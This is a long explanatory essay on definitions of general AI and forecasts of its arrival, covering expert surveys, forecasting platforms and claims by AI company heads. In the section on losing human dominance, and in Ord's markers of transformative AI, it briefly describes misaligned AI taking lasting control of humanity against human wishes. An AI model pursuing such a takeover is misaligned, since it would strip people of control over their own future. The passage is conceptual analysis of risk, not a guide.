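# When general AI might arrive, and whether it would end human dominance of Earth

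## What counts as general AI, and what human dominance means

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have claimed that it will arrive by a certain date, such as 2030 or the middle of the century, and that its arrival would displace humans as the dominant species on Earth. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone may expect general AI within five years and also expect humans to stay in charge of it, or may think it is a century away and still fear that humans will lose control to it.

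Claims about when general AI might arrive and whether it would end human dominance form a single argument only if they concern the same kind of AI. People have used the same few labels for AI that matches an ordinary office worker and AI that could take control of the planet, but a predicted date for the first is not a prediction for the second.

### The thresholds people put dates on

The most common term for general AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists several definitions in use. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify how much counts as "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI against a well-educated adult across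 ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and give OpenAI's GPT-4 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 57 percent. A stricter standard is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as paperwork, so the bar is considerably higher than OpenAI's. Sarma and colleagues, following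 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, use the same abbreviation for a lower standard, AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

AI Impacts asked other respondents a differently worded question, about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' answers put FAOL and the point at which machines can do every task decades apart, although the two should fall at about the same time because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts asked only whether the machines could be built. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, which would account for some of the gap if the question had included it.

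Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) offers some rough markers in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought: AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from those its makers or users intended. Unlike the first two markers, the third concerns what the AI could do rather than what it has done.

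Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. AI Impacts asked about a similar idea, machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", but counted "vastly cheaper" as one way of being vastly better. A machine no more intelligent than a person would therefore qualify in the survey if it did the same work for a thousandth of the wage, though it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

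An AI system could meet some of these thresholds and not others. Suppose a company builds an AI, Desk, that can do any job a person can do through a computer, about as well as a competent professional and for less money. Desk has no body, nobody has robots that could do skilled manual work, and the company has not yet let anyone outside use Desk.

| Threshold | Does Desk pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
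| AGI as most economically valuable work | Arguably | It depends on how much of that work is manual |
| AGI as the cognition of a well-educated adult | Yes | Competent professional work draws on all of it |
| TED-AI | No | Desk is competent, and top experts are better |
| HLMI, as AI Impacts words it | No | Desk cannot lay a brick |
| Full automation of labour | No | No one could yet build a machine bricklayer |
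| Transformative AI | No | Nothing outside the company has changed |
| Superintelligence | No | Many humans outperform it |

The AI that changes the world most does not have to meet the most demanding definition. Desk's abilities stay the same if the company rents out ten million copies. It still cannot lay a brick, so it still fails the HLMI test. But if those copies double the pace of research, or permanently put enough office workers out of work, Desk has become transformative.

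Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in early 2026 that AGI had arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his standard for AGI was an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

The months Desk spent inside the company also matter. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The lag may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until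 2045 can both be right.

### How to read a timeline

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the possible dates of arrival. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is 50 percent likely. An 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent chance of arrival before it starts and a 10 percent chance of arrival after it ends. Nearly all AI timelines have a right skew, a long tail towards later dates, because arrival can come only a little sooner than expected but might come much later. This tail usually makes the median later than the mode.

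Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, and many people associate him with a 2027 arrival date. As Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

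No single year conveys that information. A listener who hears "2028" learns the most likely year but will not guess that Kokotajlo thought later arrival almost three times as probable. "2030" is better, but most people will take it to mean 2029 to 2031. Ord also sorts the same forecast by American presidential terms: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for everything later. So Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, thought arrival after January 2037 nearly as likely as arrival before January 2029. Commentators could accurately quote him either as warning that AI might overtake experts within three years or as allowing that it might take more than ten.

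Naming a year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. The forecaster may mean it as a median, but Ord thinks most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was no longer his median but an illustrative early case, yet many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

The figures are out of date. Two weeks after Ord's essay, AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, moved its median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming no one deliberately slows development much. That is a big move in eight months, but the date is still uncertain, and even at 65 percent there is about a one in three chance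 that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later.

### Whether general AI has already arrived

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current AI already has general intelligence. According to Johnson's report for the university, they look for breadth, meaning ability across many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They drop any requirement that no individual human could meet, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every subject. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle is gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots,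 had cleared the lower two tiers. The four argue that people who would be convinced by this record that a stranger had general intelligence should also be convinced that a machine has it.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this mistakes test scores for intelligence. They said that older definitions of AGI required flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that similar answers can come from very different processes. In an experiment they cited, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently. They also played down AI proofs of open problems in mathematics as fast recombination of known techniques.

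The mathematical part of that reply looks weaker than it did in February. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it, but the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny at the time. Astra also scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9 percent when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. This is fairly close to the competence in unfamiliar situations that Quattrociocchi and colleagues wanted to see, though ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. Neither result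 addresses the complaint about overconfidence.

People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they agree on what machines can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers generality and level of ability independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. For Agüera y Arcas, AGI therefore arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the *Nature* comment, argues that the main problem is the question itself, noting that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said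 of AGI in September 2026, "I do think we're there", and Huang again declared that it had arrived, but neither offered a definition or a test. According to AGI Society, no generally accepted test exists.

Ord explains why the argument broke out when it did by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers at the foot of the mountain can talk sensibly about climbing into the cloud and then above it, but once they are in the thickening haze, they cannot agree on when they entered. Both concepts are more useful to people planning for AGI than to people already living through its arrival. Ord would set the bar for AGI a little higher than the *Nature* paper does, but in March 2026 he already thought it debatable whether AGI had arrived.

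If Chen and his colleagues are right, machines have had general intelligence for some time while humans went on running the planet, so generality alone does not end human dominance. The argument that AI will displace humans then has to rest on some higher level of ability, or on how widely people use the machines and how much they let the machines decide.

### What it would mean to lose dominance

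Human dominance means that human decisions determine what happens on Earth more than the decisions of any other kind of agent. It does not depend on total weight or numbers. Plants outweigh humanity thousands of times over but make no decisions, and although chickens outnumber people, people decide how many chickens hatch. Dominance also does not make humans more valuable than other creatures, just as an empire's control of a colony does not make the colonists' lives worth more. This definition leaves open whether it would be bad for humans to lose their position.

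The definition is comparative, so humans can be dominant without controlling everything. Droughts and viruses can wreck human plans, but they don't end human dominance because they have no plans of their own to impose. The definition also doesn't require humans to agree with each other, or most humans to have any say. Humans would still be dominant in a world ruled by a single human dictator.

Human dominance is harder to judge when people delegate decisions to AI. An airliner on autopilot remains under human control as long as the pilot can switch the autopilot off, and a government that lets AI draft its budget has given up little if ministers can still reject the draft. Humans lose dominance when they can no longer take the decisions back. That could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, or gradually, with people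 consenting at every step.

Extinction would end human dominance, but humans could also lose dominance without going extinct. The California condor is alive today because people captured the last wild birds in 1987, bred them and released their descendants. The condors had no control over any of this. Humans could end up in a similar position, numerous and even comfortable, while something else controls their future.

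Surveys tend not to separate human extinction from loss of power. AI Impacts asked researchers for a single probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects everyone to die could therefore give the same answer as one who expects people to survive without power.

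## When AI researchers expect human-level AI

AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave, as a group, a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2042. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey was the fourth round of one that AI Impacts began in 2016, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In the first round, the 50 percent date was 2061.

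In the fourth round, other researchers from the same pool expected the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, in 2098. Nobody has fully explained why this date is so much later than 2042, and how far to trust the 2042 date depends largely on the reason.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues working in or near AI when there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected it within 20 years, almost another third said 50 years, and the rest said longer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys, points out that this doesn't fit the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. Michie's respondents thought human-level AI was further off than most later groups did.

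| Survey | Respondents | What they dated | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | A computing system with adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| AI@50, 2006 | People at a conference for AI's 50th anniversary | Computers that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
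| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on the impacts of AGI | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 to 2050, depending on the group |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 2060 |
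| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2042 |

The early surveys were small and asked about different things. Some respondents were asked about the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person, and some of them may have thought ordinary fluent chat would be enough. Among the surveys that asked when human-level AI would be 50 percent likely, Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012 gave the earliest median, 2035. Kruel asked only about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. That excludes manual work, so an earlier date makes sense.

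Many of the early respondents were also enthusiasts. People who think AGI is feasible are more likely to work on it and attend conferences about it, and people tend to be optimistic about how soon their own projects will succeed. But these people also knew the work best. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom partly addressed this bias by polling several groups. The median date was 2040 at an AGI conference, 2048 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek AI association, a group of just 26. The enthusiasts gave the earliest date, but only by eight to ten years.

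The fourth group was meant to be the 100 most cited people in AI, and 29 people replied. In their letter to this group, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, non-experts expected human-level AI sooner than experts did. The median date was 2039 among 548 non-experts, 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts.

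Unlike the conference polls, the AI Impacts surveys went to everyone the group could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that for the fourth and latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10 percent, or 2,052 people, responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

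The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier at an uneven pace. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, despite GPT-3 and other advances that impressed the field. It then moved by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT, and by another five years in the fourteen months after that. The 2016 survey put HLMI 45 years away, and the 2024 survey put it 18 years away.

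The new venues probably didn't cause the jump in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns against direct comparison with a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, because Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. That survey's median of 2059 seems to fit with stable views before 2022, subject to those differences.

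### How the answers become one date

The date 2042 is a point on a curve that AI Impacts builds from all respondents' answers. It randomly assigns half of them to estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half to estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

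Three points don't make a full timeline, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail to the right, and choose the curve whose probabilities come closest to the three points. Then they average all the fitted curves, year by year, into one combined curve. If half the curves are at 80 percent in 2050 and the other half are at 20 percent, the combined curve is at 50 percent. The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50 percent.

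An example with two respondents shows how this differs from averaging their dates. Suppose Mara's median for HLMI is 10 years from now, Olav's is 100, and each has an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the respondent's median.

| Years from now | Mara | Olav | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
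| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 232 | Almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The mean of their medians is 55 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50 percent after about 26. By then Mara is fairly sure that HLMI has arrived, and Olav gives it a 16 percent chance, so the combined median is much closer to Mara's date than to Olav's. The combined curve takes 232 years to reach 90 percent because Mara is almost certain of HLMI by year 55, and the rise after that comes almost entirely from Olav's forecast. The real data show the same pattern. In the 2023 round, the combined HLMI curve reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, but 90 percent only in 2186.

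Averaging the dates themselves would be much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. A few people had entered enormous numbers, and even one such number can raise a mean without limit. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because every answer must be between 0 and 100 percent.

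Averaging also loses information. Someone who gives HLMI a 0.1 percent chance by a certain year thinks it a tenth as likely as someone who says 1 percent, but the two answers have almost the same effect on an average. Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight, but it doesn't work when people answer 0 or 100 percent, as many did. He chose the median of the curves, with little confidence that it was better than the mean. If a third respondent, Wen, has a median of 40 years, the median curve is Wen's and reaches 50 percent at 40 years, while the mean of the three curves gets there at about 31. If Mara then changed her estimate from ten years to two, the median would stay at 40.

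The combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that matched every answer exactly. Some of the individual gamma fits are terrible, though, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent.

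Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the two forms at random, so the groups should hold the same views on average. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and using only one form would have given roughly 2040 or 2057. Grace and her co-authors had found the same effect in 2016 and 2022.

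Researchers also disagree more than the headline date suggests. The band AI Impacts drew around its combined curve shows only the uncertainty in the average, which is small because the sample is large. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

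### Why full automation is dated 56 years after HLMI

By definition, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or slightly earlier, because it requires only that machines able to do the work "could be built", not that they already exist. Yet in every round, researchers have predicted FAOL decades later than HLMI. The dates below for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

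| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Random assignment again rules out the simplest explanation, that the two questions went to different sorts of people. It also means that no respondent gave both dates, so none had the chance to notice the conflict.

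The only difference in the instructions was that AI Impacts told people answering the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Some respondents may therefore have allowed for a war or a collapse that delays automation when they answered the FAOL question. This can't account for much of the gap, though. Among respondents in 2023 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that difference, a respondent would have to think a disaster that stops AI progress more than 90 percent likely within those 20 years. The furthest fixed year also differed slightly, at 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, but this can't explain a gap that is already present at 20 years.

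Some respondents may have considered adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it, because a job brings to mind employers, licences, unions and customers in a way that a task doesn't. Even Sarma and colleagues read FAOL as including adoption, and a machine learning researcher who spends 15 minutes on the whole survey could easily do the same.

The order of the questions probably mattered too. Before asking about FAOL, AI Impacts asked respondents when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. A respondent who has just answered 2100 for one occupation cannot sensibly answer 2050 for all of them. People who answered the HLMI question were not asked these questions first. Many of them may have read "every task" and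 thought of the tasks that AI was getting better at, without looking for the hardest ones.

That seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but no one has tested it. AI Impacts could test it by asking half the respondents the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. According to Portfolio, the latest round left it unclear, and differences in definition and framing explain part of the gap.

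If the order of the questions explains the gap between the two dates, 2098 may be the more careful answer to the question as worded, since those respondents had considered the jobs that would take longest. The 2042 date would then be closer to a forecast of machines that can do most things, and so more relevant to general AI, which has to do nearly all intellectual work but doesn't have to lay bricks or perform surgery. Someone who did mean every task when answering the HLMI question should expect general AI before 2042, though AI Impacts didn't ask how long before.

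AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would need another ten at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because human-level performance in one research area is easier to reach than human-level performance at everything. A similar question has also produced a much longer estimate. When the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts around 2012, most thought their fields had come less than a tenth of the way in 20 years, which implied a wait of more than 200 years.

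Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) into a single curve, with a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He argues that people will cite one date anyway, and that they pick the earlier one. He checked 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling would stop this selective quotation. But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree, and the FAOL answers were themselves split. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the probability of FAOL near zero and another near 100 percent, so a date in the middle describes few of them. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already blends fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree, and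 that anyone who objects to pooling should object to that as well.

The gap is a reason to doubt any single date. Averaging many guesses cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares because of how a question is worded. The forecast date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier over four survey rounds, and asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the date by about three times as much.

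Changes between rounds are somewhat more trustworthy, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so any bias it causes should be similar each time. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, however, HLMI moved one year earlier and FAOL moved 28 years later. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Between 2022 and 2023, HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers had evidently changed their minds much more about HLMI than about the steps towards it. They badly misjudged some of those steps, particularly in mathematics.

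### Who answers and who does not

The response rate to AI Impacts' survey has fallen in every round, from 21 percent in 2016 to 17, then 15, then about 10 percent in 2024. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that a rate of around 10 percent is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited. A low rate does little harm if the people who reply think like those who don't, but it leaves more room for the two groups to differ.

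Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace, who has led all four rounds, defends the method in *FAQ* and describes how her team tried to limit this bias. It offered respondents $50, sent repeated reminders, and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95 percent of those who answered one finished the survey, which suggests that few quit out of annoyance at its topic.

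She mainly addresses the charge that people worried about AI inflated the answers on extinction and disempowerment, but some of her evidence also applies to the predicted dates. In 2023 only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so people with a cause to promote can't have made up much of the sample. The same figure is also a reason to trust the answers less, because more than nine in ten respondents were dating something they hadn't thought about extensively. They are experts in building AI, and few of them have any training in forecasting.

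Her team also looked up demographic details for many of the people who had not replied. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84 percent of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so the combined date would have been somewhat earlier if they had replied at the same rate as everyone else. Women took part at about 66 percent of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have shifted the results far.

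A more serious omission is researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. A researcher whose employer keeps the work secret never receives an invitation. Unlike most academics, these researchers have seen unreleased models and know what is planned next. They also have the same reasons for optimism as the people at the early AGI conferences. Leaving them out removes some of the best-informed forecasters along with some of the most biased, and probably makes the survey's date later.

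### Views since December 2024

The 1,580 researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey answered at the end of 2024, and the results were published 21 months later. The responses predate all the progress of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar environments and the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The same survey today would very likely produce a date earlier than 2042. How much earlier is hard to guess from the previous rounds, because researchers' forecasts hardly changed in the six years to 2022 and then changed a lot in one year.

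A much smaller poll gives some idea of current opinion. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. Only 3.9 percent thought AGI impossible.

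The 2042 and 2030 dates are not directly comparable, so they don't show a drop. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. That is a far lower bar than HLMI because the system doesn't have to do manual work or be cheaper than people. Cybernews also asked for a single answer instead of a set of probabilities, and its sample of 103 people was small.

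Its respondents were no more consistent than those of AI Impacts. Just over half said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 percent were sure that current methods were enough. Yet 22.3 percent said that AGI was already here, so at least a few people thought it existed without being sure that current methods could produce it.

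## What forecasters and company heads expect, and how past forecasts have fared

Most of the forecasters, heads of AI companies and people working on AI safety who have predicted when general AI will arrive expect it before 2042, the date given by surveyed researchers. The main exception is a panel whose experts gave a median date of 2050.

### Dates from outside the research surveys

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. About 1,900 people have made predictions about general AI there.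 The organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, polled their guests in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

| Who | Date of forecast | What they dated | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 2050 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
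| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2026 | One system that passes a list of tests | September 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2026 | One system that passes a harder list, with robotics | November 2030 (median) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | 2033 (median) |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 (median) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
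| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, without a definition | Already here |

To meet LEAP's high bar, a company has to be selling an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. LEAP's members predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that this had happened, rather than when it would happen, so an AI that a company kept to itself would not count.

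The 2050 date also applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The 50 percent chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent overall. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, or 60 percent overall. The overall chance would reach 50 percent between those years, at about 2057. That date is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

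On average, the same experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture has, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance that the panel will have recognised it by 2039. Many of them seem to think that AI could transform the world before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, or before half the panel agrees that it has.

Metaculus forecasters give a 50 percent chance of general AI by November 2030 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. In 2020 their median was about 50 years away. By February 2025 it was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A year later it had moved later, to 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts. It has since returned to 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition is too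 strict because it requires general robotic skills, which remote office work doesn't, and too lax because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

The safety leaders agreed with each other more than most groups do. Half of them gave a median between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave one later than 2045. Some of this agreement probably reflects who was invited, since people who expect AGI in a hundred years have little reason to work on its dangers now.

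Amodei's forecast is the oldest in the table. He added in February 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, according to Forethought. Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His standard for AGI is demanding. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, mentions his "Einstein Test" of whether an AI that knew only pre-relativity physics could come up with relativity itself.

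Ord's 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years (2029 to 2126). He argues that no one should be confident in a narrow range, because well-informed people disagree widely and a confident person has to assume that equally capable people see the matter less clearly. Most forecasters who publish a full distribution also give a broad one.

### Definitions explain part of the spread

Some of these people are predicting different events. Several of the safety leaders said they gave later dates because of physical work, and one put the difference at one to three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone being dead. A forecaster could put decades between the first and last of these, or think the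 last will never happen.

Forecasts differ widely even when they use the same definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours compares two groups that used the Metaculus definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who followed AI much more closely, gave about a 28 percent chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the 18-year difference, but Samotsvety's members were also already more inclined to think AI was important.

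The safety leaders' question is also worded almost exactly like AI Impacts' question about the full automation of labour, but the safety leaders said 2033 and the researchers said 2098. "More than 90 percent of roles" is an easier standard than every occupation, and the safety leaders answered 14 months later, after a lot of progress. Those two differences seem too small to explain a 65-year gap, so the two groups probably also hold very different beliefs about AI.

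Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines. The gap between LEAP's experts and Hassabis looks mostly like this kind of disagreement. Both are predicting when AI will be able to do intellectual work at a high human level, and waiting for a panel to agree might add a few years, but not twenty.

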